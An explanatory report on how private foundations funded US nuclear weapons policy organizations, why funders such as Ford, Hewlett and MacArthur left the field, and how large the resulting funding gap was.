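# The collapse of nuclear philanthropy and the turn of nonproliferation organizations to AI funding

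## How was nuclear policy work paid for before MacArthur left?

Governments do most of the work on nuclear weapons policy, but a small set of think tanks, university centers and advocacy groups, many of them in the United States, also works on it. These organizations and the foundations that fund them make up the nuclear field. In 2021 the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, by then one of the field's two largest private funders, announced that it would stop funding nuclear work. Around the same time, funding for work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) grew, and several organizations with roots in preventing nuclear war started AI programs. A common explanation is that they did so because they lost nuclear funding. Other big funders had left before MacArthur, and those departures give some idea of how these organizations respond when a funder leaves.

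### What the organizations do

A nonproliferation organization is a nonprofit founded to prevent the spread or use of nuclear weapons. Its staff study arsenals and treaties, train young specialists, brief legislators, and host "track II" meetings, where experts and former officials from rival states talk informally. In *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, for example, Benedict, Platz and Schlater credit the Federation of American Scientists with using freedom-of-information requests to learn and publish how many nuclear weapons the United States owns. Occasionally these organizations help remove nuclear material. When a US effort to remove highly enriched uranium from a Serbian reactor stalled because officials lacked legal authority for some of the expenses, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) contributed $5 million, according to The Foreign Service Journal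 (2007).

Mostly, though, nuclear policy work produces advice that governments adopt or ignore. The field's favorite success is the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, under which the United States paid to dismantle and secure weapons of the former Soviet Union. Scholars on foundation grants developed the idea, and Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar turned it into law. Kennette Benedict directed MacArthur's peace and security program at the time. Benedict (2004) put the philanthropic investment at about $2 million, against a government program of nearly $8 billion that had dismantled over 6,000 warheads. That ratio would appeal to a foundation, but Benedict was praising work that her own foundation had supported, and the collapse of the Soviet Union was a large part of why the government adopted the idea.

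Nuclear policy work has few obvious funders besides foundations. Anyone can use a treaty proposal without buying it, and everyone benefits when a war is prevented, whether or not they contributed. Governments are the obvious customers, but a report may criticize the government that would pay for it. The general public is not much help either. Chris Wing, who ran the Ford Foundation's peace and security grants from 1995, argued in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Chris Wing* (2023) that the labor, civil rights and women's movements lasted because they addressed problems in people's daily lives, and that nuclear weapons are not that kind of problem. A few very rich donors are the exception, such as Ted Turner and Warren Buffett, who largely funded NTI in its early years. For most other organizations, Arms Control Wonk's *The Gift of Giving* (2012), whose author first warned readers of his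 conflicts of interest, said that new policy ideas "would dry up without foundations".

### Kinds of money

The terms of a grant matter about as much as its size. General operating support can be spent on anything, including rent and salaries. A project grant pays for named activities, outputs and dates, plus some overhead at whatever indirect cost rate the funder allows. If that rate is too low to cover accounting, office space and fundraising, a group can win many project grants and still be short of money. Government contracts and grants pay for work that an agency wants, on the agency's terms. Corporate donations can be flexible, but a company that gives to a nuclear policy group may well make weapons or reactors, which can create a conflict of interest when the group writes about them.

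General operating support was scarce well before MacArthur left. The Hewlett Foundation, a California grantmaker, ran a nuclear program from 2008 to 2014. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) reports that grantees described Hewlett as one of the few nuclear funders that provided such support. One grantee used the money for a half-time communications person, who handled the press and recruited new organizations into the campaign for New START, the 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A project grant written a year earlier would probably not have covered this.

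Benedict had described the opposite case in 2004. Foundations were asking for demonstrable results and shifting from operating support to project grants of one to three years. Each grant required another proposal and another list of results, and each contributed less to the organization as a whole. Staff spent their time raising money while the capacity to raise it shrank, until the organization was, in her phrase, "hollowed out". She also thought the demand for measurable results made groups stress their differences, so that even tiny ones resisted merging. Because Benedict was a funder, her criticism is more credible than the same complaint from a grantee.

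### From 75 foundations to 25

The Ford Foundation was the first to fund nuclear policy work on a large scale. In 1973 its board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control, including $3 million for Harvard (Evangelista 2025, *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*). MacArthur followed in 1984, and its first program director, Ruth Adams, awarded $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years. Evangelista, a Cornell political scientist who has worked on such grants, calls the 1970s and 1980s the Golden Age.

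The number of foundations funding international security was already falling in the 1980s. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, then a MacArthur vice president, that found 75 foundations making grants in the field in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The number had dropped by 20 before the Berlin Wall fell, so the end of the Cold War can't be the whole explanation. The count covers all of international security, including non-nuclear work, and doesn't show how much money the foundations gave. Some of the remaining funders gave large sums. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World*, a hostile account, reports that MacArthur's global security program awarded $27.5 million in 1997 and that a program of Carnegie Corporation of New York spent $13.2 million.

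(Carnegie Corporation is a foundation: it makes grants. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a Washington think tank that receives them, sometimes from Carnegie Corporation. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, founded both, and people in the field confuse outsiders by calling either one "Carnegie".)

Many funders left, some because they thought arms control had stalled, Benedict observed at the time. Others thought the problem was on its way to being solved. Wing recalled that when she arrived at Ford in 1995, the Soviet Union was gone, Russia and the United States were cooperating, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, had just become permanent. Some influential people concluded, she said, that nuclear issues were becoming less important. Wallerstein added that many analysts doubted private money had done much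 to end the Cold War. These views nearly contradict one another, but a board could use any of them to justify spending the money on something else.

Ford had tried to protect at least one grantee against this. In 1978 it offered Cornell's Peace Studies Program a permanent endowment of $500,000, on condition that the university add $250,000 and contribute $30,000 a year, rising over time. Evangelista writes that Cornell never made the yearly contribution. According to an internal 1983 memo, the university might also have been "delinquent" on a related promise to raise more endowment. Later appeals to administrators failed, and by then nobody at Ford seems to have been checking.

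### Jones, Ford and Hewlett leave

The largest loss of funding before MacArthur left came in September 2001, when the W. Alton Jones Foundation of Charlottesville, Virginia, dissolved. Benedict estimated that it gave $10 to $12 million a year, out of about $40 million for the whole peace and security field. She dated its departure to 2000, but *Lost foundation*, in the local newspaper The Hook, is more reliable because it was written as the closure was happening. Employees heard the press release the day it went out. The family split the $400 million endowment among three new foundations and gave no public reason. Former staff, whose severance packages included a confidentiality clause, guessed that the family thought the staff had too much control, or that the siblings wanted to fund different things. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lost its third-largest funder. George Perkovich,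 who had run the nuclear grants, had a job at the Carnegie Endowment by January.

A family quarrel, or just a family's wish to go separate ways, explains Jones's withdrawal from nuclear funding better than a loss of faith in the work does. Jones shut down its much-noticed environmental work on the same day, and a foundation that had lost faith in one program could have closed only that one. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, writes that Jones and Ford withdrew because they saw few opportunities for charitable money to change policy, and perhaps somebody at Jones did think so.

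The John Merck Fund left in the same year and is a much clearer example of Onderco's explanation. Its *Disarmament Grantmaking* records 482 disarmament grants worth $16.5 million. The fund's staff write there that the board admired the grantees' work but decided that a foundation of its size could achieve more on the environment than on governments' nuclear decisions. These departures hurt grantees severely. The Kirsch Foundation, a California funder that lobbied alongside its grantees, estimated in *The Nuclear Weapons Crisis* that the field had lost one-third of its annual funding. That is slightly more than Benedict's figures imply for Jones alone, but the two are compatible once Merck's departure and the fall in the stock market are included.

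In total, new money more than covered the gap. NTI began in 2001 with around $50 million a year and had about $25 million a year by 2003. But much of this went to securing nuclear material directly, and American policy groups received fewer grants than people had hoped. A policy group could therefore be laying off staff in 2003 even though overall spending on nuclear danger had risen.

Ford withdrew more slowly. Wing's program spent roughly $50 million over ten years from 1995, though that also covered regional conflicts and military budgets, and keeping nuclear weapons in it was her own decision. The accounts of why Ford later stopped, including Onderco's above, come from outside the foundation. Evangelista describes a turn to domestic social justice and education in the 1990s. That date is too early for the nuclear grants, because Wing was still making them and Benedict recorded an increase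 in Ford's peace and security money in the middle of the decade. Persbo and Seyle put the exit in the 2000s.

Hewlett's departure is the best documented. The foundation entered the field when the politics looked promising, after four senior American statesmen called in 2007 for a world free of nuclear weapons and Barack Obama won the presidency. It made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, and over half went to five organizations, including $4.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment. Hewlett's staff had always meant the program to be temporary, though they had set no end date. Other funders didn't share that understanding. They told ORS Impact that the exit was abrupt and opaque, and that they would have liked a say before the decision.

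The simplest reading of Hewlett's exit is that it ended a temporary program and told its partners late. Onderco groups Hewlett with MacArthur as a funder that left for lack of measurable progress. This view has some support, since Hewlett had set itself over 100 policy targets in seven years, far more than about $3 million a year could plausibly achieve. But its program officers judged that over 80% of the grants met their targets, though ORS Impact doubted that figure because grantees who admit failure risk losing their next grant. The evaluation came out in 2015, after the last grants, so it can't have caused the exit. The consulting program officer who wrote about it for the Hewlett Foundation concluded that funders should stop judging policy work by visible wins.

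### Turning to government

Organizations that lost a foundation's support first competed harder for the money that remained, according to the Kirsch Foundation. Some then tried working together. In 2002 Kirsch and the Ploughshares Fund, a San Francisco foundation devoted to nuclear issues, began paying for a full-time lobbyist shared by ten arms control groups. They also gave the groups grants.

Persbo and Seyle say that many organizations sought public money because the big foundations withdrew in the 2000s, a choice they consider logical since managing nuclear risk serves the public. Later the public money also shrank. They name no organizations and give no amounts, and both have a stake in this account. Persbo directs the Open Nuclear Network, a nuclear risk group, and Seyle is a senior officer of its parent, which also makes grants. People now allege the same pattern with AI, in which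 organizations lose one funder and turn to another kind that is available. But governments were paying for nuclear work, or something close to it, so the organizations could keep working on roughly the same subject.

The clearest example of how a change of client can affect research is a university program that was not specifically nuclear. In 2008 the Pentagon launched the Minerva Research Initiative, which paid social scientists $15 to $20 million a year to study national security questions. Evangelista recounts how Jason Lyall, a political scientist, used Minerva money and declassified data to study airstrikes in Afghanistan and Iraq. Lyall found that insurgent attacks around the places bombed became more frequent and more lethal after the strikes. Some listeners at one briefing were delighted, because they thought the Air Force could use such predictable attacks for targeting. They offered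 him fresher data if he would run the analysis in near-real time, and he declined. At another point the military froze his access to data for nearly a year after WikiLeaks published secret files that had nothing to do with him. The Trump administration terminated Minerva in 2025.

Lyall was free to say no, and he published what he found. Even so, the episode suggests why people in the field have valued foundation money. Carl Robichaud, who then made nuclear grants at Carnegie Corporation, told Open Philanthropy (2014), another grantmaker, that groups with philanthropic support can often offer more independent analysis. But he was speaking as a funder, and foundations have preferences too. Evangelista reports that in 2015 MacArthur staff told two scholars who wanted to continue a nuclear disarmament project that they should study "nuclear stability at low numbers" instead.

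### MacArthur and Carnegie Corporation

By the 2010s, nuclear policy work depended on very few donors. The Peace and Security Funders Group (2010), a network of grantmakers, counted $257 million in peace and security grants for 2008 and 2009 combined, over a third of it from two large foundations. The largest share went to controlling and eliminating weapons, mainly nuclear ones. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in *Nuclear weapons policy* that several major American foundations gave around $30 million a year for work on nuclear weapons, mostly for policy research and graduate training in the United States.

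In the mid-2010s five of the largest funders, MacArthur, Carnegie Corporation, Hewlett, the Skoll Foundation and the Ploughshares Fund, started N Square to bring new ideas into the field. N Square's *A New Kind of Initiative* described the field as "small, siloed, and shrinking". Hewlett was already leaving it. Some of the money Ploughshares gave out came from other funders, including $3.3 million from Hewlett and a grant from Kirsch.

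MacArthur had the longest record of any funder still active on this scale. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* counts nearly 2,000 grants totaling roughly $550 million since 1984. The foundation's early grants helped build Stanford's security center, Harvard's Managing the Atom project, and the nonproliferation program at Monterey, California. Carnegie Corporation had funded the field for about as long, and gave over $30 million a year for international peace and security in general, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. After Hewlett left, these two were, for most purposes, the only American foundations an organization could ask for a large nuclear grant.

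## Why did MacArthur leave, and how did it wind the program down?

The MacArthur Foundation had 18 programs when Julia Stasch became its president in 2014, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. She wanted far fewer, and replaced most of them with four "Big Bets", large programs each with a measurable goal and a time limit, on climate change, American criminal justice, Nigeria and nuclear weapons. The programs the foundation closed included its broader peace and security program.

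In December 2015, the board endorsed the nuclear bet, which aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material (highly enriched uranium and plutonium) and eliminate existing stockpiles. Every nuclear weapon requires at least one of the two. According to the launch announcement, the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the world had nearly 2,000 tons of these materials, enough for the existing arsenals and tens of thousands of additional weapons. The goal looked more realistic then than it does now, because a series of Nuclear Security Summits during the Obama years had led many countries to reduce or give up their holdings.

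MacArthur's grants changed less than its goal did. Inside Philanthropy's *Scary Stakes* described the program as largely the same work with a sharper focus. MacArthur kept funding talks with Russian experts, briefings for Congress and research on Iran and North Korea, but it would now ultimately judge its strategy by whether there was a worldwide agreement on uranium and plutonium. A group could therefore do good work on US-Russian relations for years while the larger strategy was failing.

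MacArthur hired ORS Impact, the firm that had evaluated Hewlett's nuclear program, to track the bet from November 2017. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) describes a timetable in which a stable "nuclear regime", its term for the treaties, agreements and norms that restrain nuclear weapons, would be in place by 2025. Governments could then negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The 2025 date depended on voters electing a supportive US president in 2020, and even then enough progress would take that president's entire term.

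The first Trump administration made this much harder. Emma Belcher, who directed the program, wrote that her team had re-examined its strategy and "decided adjustments were needed", but would keep focusing on weapons-usable material. In September 2017 the board endorsed spending more on protecting existing treaties. But Gienapp and colleagues found no significant change in methods, areas of work or expected outcomes. MacArthur was now mostly funding work to prevent setbacks, but still measured its success against an agreement that would bring major improvements.

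### The review

By June 2020 the program had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organizations. The evaluators interviewed grantees, officials and outside experts, surveyed grantees and funders, and analyzed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons. They credited grantees with contributing to several policy decisions:

- the closure of a plutonium fuel facility in South Carolina
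- research money for running US Navy submarines on low-enriched uranium, which is not usable in weapons
- workable options for Japan's surplus plutonium
- plans for long-term storage in Finland

These results are real but fall far short of a global agreement. Meanwhile, the United States had left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the Open Skies treaty on observation flights and the nuclear deal with Iran, and efforts to negotiate a treaty against producing weapons material had stalled. The evaluators judged the nuclear regime "considerably weaker" than when the program began and doubted that grantees were well placed to address the causes.

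People in the field still quote Gienapp and colleagues, who saw no clear "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 unless the landscape evolved "in ways that facilitate progress" and MacArthur changed its strategy and investments. They were more pessimistic about the 2030 agreement and attached no such condition.

The MacArthur Foundation omitted the "unless" clause from its summary of the review, although it limited the finding to the "existing" strategy. It also cautioned that the evaluators had assessed one strategy with its own deadlines, and that applying their findings to the wider field would be "a misuse of this report". The board had used the review as one of several inputs.

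The evaluators wrote their report to help MacArthur adjust the program, and they listed opportunities it could pursue. For example, the United States and Russia had both declared some of their uranium and plutonium surplus to military needs, and nobody had a framework for managing the risks of new reactor designs. Joe Biden's election in November 2020, after the evaluators had finished, met the condition behind the 2025 date.

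### The exit, step by step

MacArthur decided to leave anyway. In *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, Kalionzes and Schlater, who were program officers on the nuclear team, date the decision to the end of 2020. Early in 2021, they and their managing director, Valerie Chang, prepared readers for the exit in a public post, *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*. They welcomed Biden's election but wrote that it was probably not enough for "substantial strides" within the bet's timeline.

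In February 2021 MacArthur emailed its grantees and published the review, and staff spent the following weeks answering questions on video calls. John Tierney, a former congressman who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told his donors in *'A big blow'* (2021) that the foundation had notified him and other grantees in late spring. February is more likely to be right, because MacArthur gives that month and Inside Philanthropy describes the email. Tierney may have been thinking of a later conversation about his own grant.

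The wider public learned of MacArthur's decision to leave in July 2021, when Politico ran a story by Bryan Bender. Joan Rohlfing, president of NTI, called the decision "a big blow for the field", and grantees sent the article to their supporters with requests for money.

MacArthur had paired its exit with a final round of grants, called the Capstone, worth about $30 million over three years. The MacArthur Foundation's *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field* announced the first Capstone grants, which totaled $21.3 million and went to 28 organizations. Staff made the last grant decisions in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and began threatening to use nuclear weapons. In August, the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* (2022) announced 14 more grants worth over $6 million. The last payments were due at the end of 2023, when the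 program formally closed. Grantees had until the middle of 2024 to finish their projects, so some accounts give 2024 as the end date.

### Why leave the whole field?

MacArthur has said fairly consistently that Big Bets end by design and that this one was not going to reach its goal in time. Chang told Inside Philanthropy, in *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, that every bet gets a midpoint review and that the data for this one "did not offer a line of sight" to the goal.

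The time limit doesn't fully explain MacArthur's exit. The bet's target dates were 2025 and 2030, and the program ended earlier than planned, according to a footnote in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The missed goal is a better explanation, since the evaluators' pessimism was well founded, but it only explains why MacArthur would drop the bet on uranium and plutonium. The foundation had spent $460 million on nuclear security over the three decades before the bet, without any such goal, and it could have gone back to that. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called it "puzzling" that the board hadn't moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. In the sources reviewed here, MacArthur has not explained why it didn't.

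Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that experts had been trying to end the production of weapons material since the 1960s, so nobody should expect a breakthrough in five to ten years. Tierney pointed out that treaties had helped cut the world's arsenals from over 70,000 weapons to under 15,000 since the Reagan administration. Kimball agreed with the evaluators that the near-term prospects were poor, but he objected that the foundation had picked one of the slowest problems in arms control and then given it a short deadline. He is right about that, though both men's organizations had money at stake. MacArthur supplied $400,000 of the Arms Control Association's $1.6 million annual budget, and Tierney's center was losing $335,000 a year out of roughly $1.2 million.

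Kimball's argument shows that the bet was badly designed, but not why MacArthur responded by leaving. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, blamed the foundation's leadership. He wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that MacArthur had "grown tired" of the subject and that its new leaders preferred to bet on ending homelessness. Krepon was also a grantee, and acknowledged MacArthur's help with his book. His claim about homelessness is doubtful, since none of the Big Bets concerned it and all four were due to end between 2023 and 2026.

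Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made a similar claim on the Effective Altruism Forum. Commenting as "christian.r" under Todd (2024), *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, he wrote that his "understanding" was that MacArthur's withdrawal from the field as a whole was "ultimately driven by internal organizational politics and shifting priorities, not impact".

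This is weak evidence. Ruhl didn't work at MacArthur, named no source and was writing three years afterwards. He was also arguing that it was a good time for new donors to shape the field, which is easier to argue if MacArthur didn't leave because its grants had failed. In the same thread Sanjay, of the charity analysts SoGive, reported that a minority of the experts his group had consulted held the opposite view, that MacArthur had been "throwing a lot of good money after bad". He took this to be outsiders' opinion and hadn't checked whether anyone at the foundation shared it.

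Still, what the public record shows about MacArthur's staff and its other programs fits Ruhl's account fairly well. John Palfrey replaced Stasch as president in 2019. Belcher, who had led the nuclear program for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund. So when the board took its decision, the foundation had a new president, and the program's longtime director had gone. Palfrey later told Inside Philanthropy that "if we don't end programs, we won't be able to change with the times". He also expected MacArthur to go on funding climate work after that bet closed, in a different form, and said much the same of peace and security. On nuclear weapons, however, the foundation had already announced that it would exit the field. (It has since made grants on AI.)

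The most likely explanation is that the review gave the board a good reason to end the bet, and that nobody with enough influence wanted to replace it with another nuclear program. The first claim is well documented, but the second rests on the timing of two job changes and the impressions of outsiders. Confirming or refuting it would take board minutes or a candid account from a former trustee. None of these explanations involves AI.

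### The Capstone

After giving up on a global agreement, staff used the final money to strengthen the field itself, which Chang and colleagues described as a shift away from "discrete policy outcomes". The MacArthur Foundation reasoned that a field with more varied people and ideas would do better in policy debates and in raising money. It organized the grants into four "pillars". The last column of the table gives the ratings from the evaluator, ORS Impact.

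| Pillar | Purpose | Sum | Grantees | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring new people and organizations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Innovate | Challenge deterrence theory, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear attack | $4.3 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Lead | Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power as a climate solution | $3.1 million | 5 | Some progress |
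| Preserve | Give flexible support to the field's core organizations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good progress |

The four sums total just under $26 million. About $4 million more went to grants outside the pillars, including $2.6 million in final grants to organizations MacArthur had supported under the old strategy.

Half of the pillar money went to Preserve, whose grants averaged about $1.3 million, compared with roughly $420,000 for Cultivate. Preserve's recipients included NTI, the Carnegie Endowment, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Stimson Center, Harvard's Managing the Atom project and, in the second round, the Arms Control Association. Tierney's center is on neither published list of pillar grantees, though it may have received one of the final grants. Under Innovate, MacArthur paid Chatham House, a London think tank, and Managing the Atom to look for alternatives to deterrence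 theory. Lead grants went to groups such as Third Way, a center-left think tank, and the Partnership for Global Security. Cultivate supported Girl Security and the Truman Center, among others.

If MacArthur steered organizations toward new subjects as it left, it steered them toward climate change and diversity, and none of the pillars was about AI.

The Capstone's best feature was probably its terms, since much of the Preserve money was multiyear general operating support, the scarcest kind of money in the field. One recipient used its award to obtain matching funds from an individual donor, according to Chang and colleagues, and another proposed to put its final grant into an endowment for a nuclear policy fellowship. Ford's experience with the Cornell endowment suggests that such an endowment would need continued monitoring. Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin*, said she was grateful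 for three years to prepare.

### How well the Capstone worked

The evaluation came out in November 2024. ORS Impact spoke to 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024, in 32 interviews with grantees and 30 with outsiders such as nuclear experts and other funders. The evaluators also read grant reports and publications and discussed the work with MacArthur's staff. They rated each pillar on a scale from "no progress" through "some" and "mixed" to "good".

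MacArthur commissioned the study from a firm that had worked for the program since 2017, so it is not an independent audit. But grantees had no next nuclear grant to protect by hiding failures, as ORS Impact had worried they might in Hewlett's case. They might still have hoped for money from another MacArthur program, which Palfrey said publicly that some of them would get.

Preserve received the top rating, but the MacArthur Foundation had defined its goal as offering flexible support to the field's core organizations, which it could do largely by sending the money. Results were weaker on the other test, whether grantees replaced MacArthur's funding. All of them took steps to raise money, but fewer than half secured any replacement funding during the Capstone. The evaluators counted replacement of "some form or amount", so a small grant could count as a success, and their executive summary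 gives no sums. Most grantees, including some that had found new money, worried about whether they could carry on as before. A couple thought their organization or the whole field was in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident.

Cultivate received a "mixed" rating. Its grantees designed or carried out 63 policies and practices on diversity, equity and inclusion, 33 of them begun during the Capstone, and some alumni of their programs found jobs in the field. But a few grantees had noticed that newly arrived women and people of color were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions, and MacArthur was withdrawing one of the field's main sources of salaries while it recruited more people.

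The two pillars rated "some progress" had only two years, which the evaluators conceded was too short to produce much rigorous research. The people they interviewed thought that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed and saw US policy moving away from arms control and toward a nuclear buildup. On climate, Lead's grantees learned a good deal about what the different sides wanted, and acceptance of nuclear power grew after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But people who promote nuclear energy and people who worry about proliferation still distrusted each other, and few donors wanted to fund work that joined the two subjects.

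MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation leaving a field should keep coordinating with the remaining funders, and that it should have a concrete plan for ending a program from the start and be clear about that plan. MacArthur had called the nuclear bet time-limited from the beginning, but Tierney, whose center had received its grants for more than two decades, said he hadn't expected the exit and doubted that anyone he knew in the field had.

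## How much money did the nuclear field lose?

The best estimate of the loss comes from Alexandra Toma, a former director of the Peace and Security Funders Group, which keeps the main database on this kind of giving. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), she put private grants for nuclear work at about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020, about $15 million of it from MacArthur. She expected the field to lose only about $5 million a year overall, because a new funder was arriving as MacArthur left.

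The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for use in the distant future, paid $2,000 for the analysis, according to Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*. The fund's managers wanted to know what happens when a big funder abandons an important subject, and whether they should step in. Founders Pledge's researchers, who advised them, had already roughly estimated the shortfall at more than $7 million.

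### Toma's sum

MacArthur's $15 million a year would stop. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had announced a nuclear program and expected to give around $10 million a year. Annual funding would therefore fall from $47 million to $42 million, or about 11 percent. Toma expected the fall to come after 2023 because she thought the Capstone would provide about $10 million a year until then.

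Toma's job was to bring funders into peace and security work, and most of her paper urges them to fund it. She therefore had a strong reason to make the shortfall look large, but Founders Pledge pointed out that her figure was smaller than some of the press coverage implied. That makes her $5 million figure more believable, though it was still a forecast.

The weakest number in this estimate is Longview's $10 million, which was only a plan. If Longview had given half as much, the gap would have been $10 million and the field would have shrunk to $37 million. MacArthur's $15 million is also open to dispute. Longley (2020) reported in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* that the foundation was giving around $20 million a year, which would also double the gap. The two figures probably describe the same money. MacArthur's nuclear bet came to about $100 million, which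 is $20 million a year over five years, or a little over $14 million a year over the seven calendar years in Toma's average. Since her $47 million for the whole field is also a seven-year average, $15 million is the right number to subtract from it.

Toma also assumed that all the other funders would keep giving as much as before. Carnegie Corporation roughly did so in dollar terms. It planned about $8 million in nuclear grants for 2020, according to Longley, and Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced awards to 20 organizations. The foundation may make other nuclear grants in the same year. But US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2026, so the same sum pays for fewer people.

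Adjusted for inflation, the fall Toma found is closer to 30 percent than to 11. Prices in 2024 were about 28 percent higher than in 2017, the middle of her period, so the field's $42 million in 2024 could buy what about $33 million bought in 2017. Most of the fall is due to inflation, which no funder chose, but a funder that holds its budget flat for years is choosing to let its value shrink.

In April 2025 the Consortium, a group of funders that pool their grants, committed $10.2 million, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about twice Toma's annual gap, but only part of it can be additional, because her sum already included giving by two of the Consortium's four founding members, Carnegie Corporation and Longview. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* says that the Consortium's first open call drew nearly 500 applications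 and funded 12 projects, for $5.44 million in total. Open calls always attract some weak proposals, but a success rate of about one in forty suggests that the field was still short of money. Carl Robichaud, who had moved from Carnegie Corporation to Longview, told Axios that people might look back on this as the time the field "was revitalized", though as one of the funders he would be partly describing his own work.

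### The keystone

Toma warned that "the numbers alone" were misleading. She used her group's data to map which foundations funded which organizations, and she called MacArthur a "keystone". The foundation gave significant support to some of the largest organizations and also funded a number of groups that had few other major funders.

The 11 percent figure is a poor measure of what those groups stood to lose. The Arms Control Association was getting a quarter of its budget from MacArthur, and Tierney's center more than a quarter. Bender reported in Politico that the foundation sometimes provided more than half the annual funding of an institution or program. Longview's $10 million would help these organizations only if Longview chose to fund them, and new funders usually have their own priorities. The grantees therefore faced the loss of the full $15 million, about a third of the field's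 foundation money, and had to compete for any new money.

Replacing a large grant with small ones is slow because each small grant requires its own proposal. In 2008 and 2009, the average peace and security grant was about $30,000 from smaller foundations and nearly $185,000 from the 22 largest givers, according to the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* (2010). The Arms Control Association would need 14 grants of the smaller size to replace its $400,000 in general support from MacArthur.

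This is why Toma could forecast a modest fall in money and, with "very high confidence", a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She thought organizations relied on large, flexible, multi-year grants to attract talented people and take risks. Her prediction of a brain drain still seems too strong. A loss of $5 million a year would remove funding for perhaps 30 or 40 experts, which is a lot in a small field but hardly irreversible, and she didn't estimate how many would leave.

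She advised new donors to look for groups that did highly effective work and had relied heavily on MacArthur, and for promising programs at risk of being cut at organizations that could survive without it. In June 2022, she thought MacArthur's exit might make the remaining funders reconsider whether to keep paying for work on emerging technologies, a category that includes military AI, or to concentrate on existing nuclear threats.

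### The yearly totals

Toma's figures come from the *Peace and Security Funding Index*, which her group, the Peace and Security Funders Group, ran with Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations. The 2016 edition covers grants made in 2013, and the 2019 edition covers 2017. The group produced the 2016 edition with the Foundation Center, which later became part of Candid. Longley gives the index total for 2018. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, gives later versions of the totals, up to 2021, copied from the index's online map in about 2022.

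| Year of grants | Earlier published total | Total on the online map, as quoted on Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $29.8 million | – |
| 2016 | – | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $48.1 million | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $37 million | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | – | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | – | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | – | $27.2 million |

The right-hand column is probably misleading. It shows nuclear grants falling by two-thirds in three years, a collapse that would have begun before MacArthur decided to leave.

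Foundations report their grants late, so a year's total keeps growing after it is first published. On the later map, the total for 2017 was about 50 percent higher, and the total for 2018 more than doubled. Funding fell 23 percent between those two years in the earlier figures but rose 15 percent in the later ones. If the 2021 total of $27.2 million later grew in the same proportions, it would end up between $41 million and $62 million. Toma's average of $47 million falls within that range, so the $27.2 million figure doesn't show whether the field had shrunk by 2021.

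Late reporting may not explain the whole increase, though, because the index changed its categories between editions. In 2016 it listed nuclear issues under "stability", and in 2019 it listed them under preventing conflict, next to a separate heading for weapons with $44.9 million. If somebody later reclassified grants from the weapons heading as nuclear, the nuclear totals for 2017 and 2018 would have jumped without any additional money. In that case the figures for 2020 and 2021 might later be revised upward by less, and the fall might be partly real.

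### Why the totals disagree

Even complete totals would be hard to compare from year to year, because the compilers count the full grant in the year a foundation approves it, regardless of when the money is paid. The Peace and Security Funders Group recorded $34.2 million in peace and security grants from MacArthur in 2008 and $15.5 million in 2009. The 2008 figure includes several years of grants that MacArthur approved at once, among them more than $12 million for a project on security in Asia, so the drop doesn't mean that MacArthur halved its program.

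The same rule distorts the record of MacArthur's exit. The foundation's staff approved its last nuclear grants in 2022, so the index should show nothing from the program in 2023, even though recipients still had money to spend that year. An organization's budget could stay steady for a year or more after the national total dropped.

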